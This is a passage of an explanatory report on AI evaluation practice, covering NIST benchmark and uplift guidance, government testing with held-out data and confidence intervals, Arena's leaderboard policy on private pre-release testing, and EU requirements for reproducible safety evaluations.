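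NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its draft guidance on automated benchmarks, in January and its statistical report in February. Two later drafts go beyond benchmarks. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) helps organisations design assessments around their own goals. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on which NIST asked for comments in November, gives guidance on measuring "uplift", or how much having an AI system improves what people can do.

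Government evaluators have also changed their methods. In July, NIST launched a testing programme that uses data developers can't see in advance. It will start with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The same month, British and American evaluators published 95% intervals with their benchmark results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

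Arena has adopted some of the changes its critics asked for. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model tested before release has a preliminary score until enough people have voted on the public version. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. But developers may still test several versions in private, and Arena shares those results only with them. The preliminary score rule reduces the benefit of a lucky score, but it doesn't reveal how many versions a developer tried.

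Laboratories follow some of the recommendations in their research. For Humanity's First Exam, the elementary counterpart to Humanity's Last Exam, Kelly and colleagues at Google ran every prompt six times, removed faulty questions and classified the errors. Such a paper doesn't show how a company chooses which scores to publish when it launches a model. European rules put some pressure on companies when those scores concern safety. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results hold outside the test.
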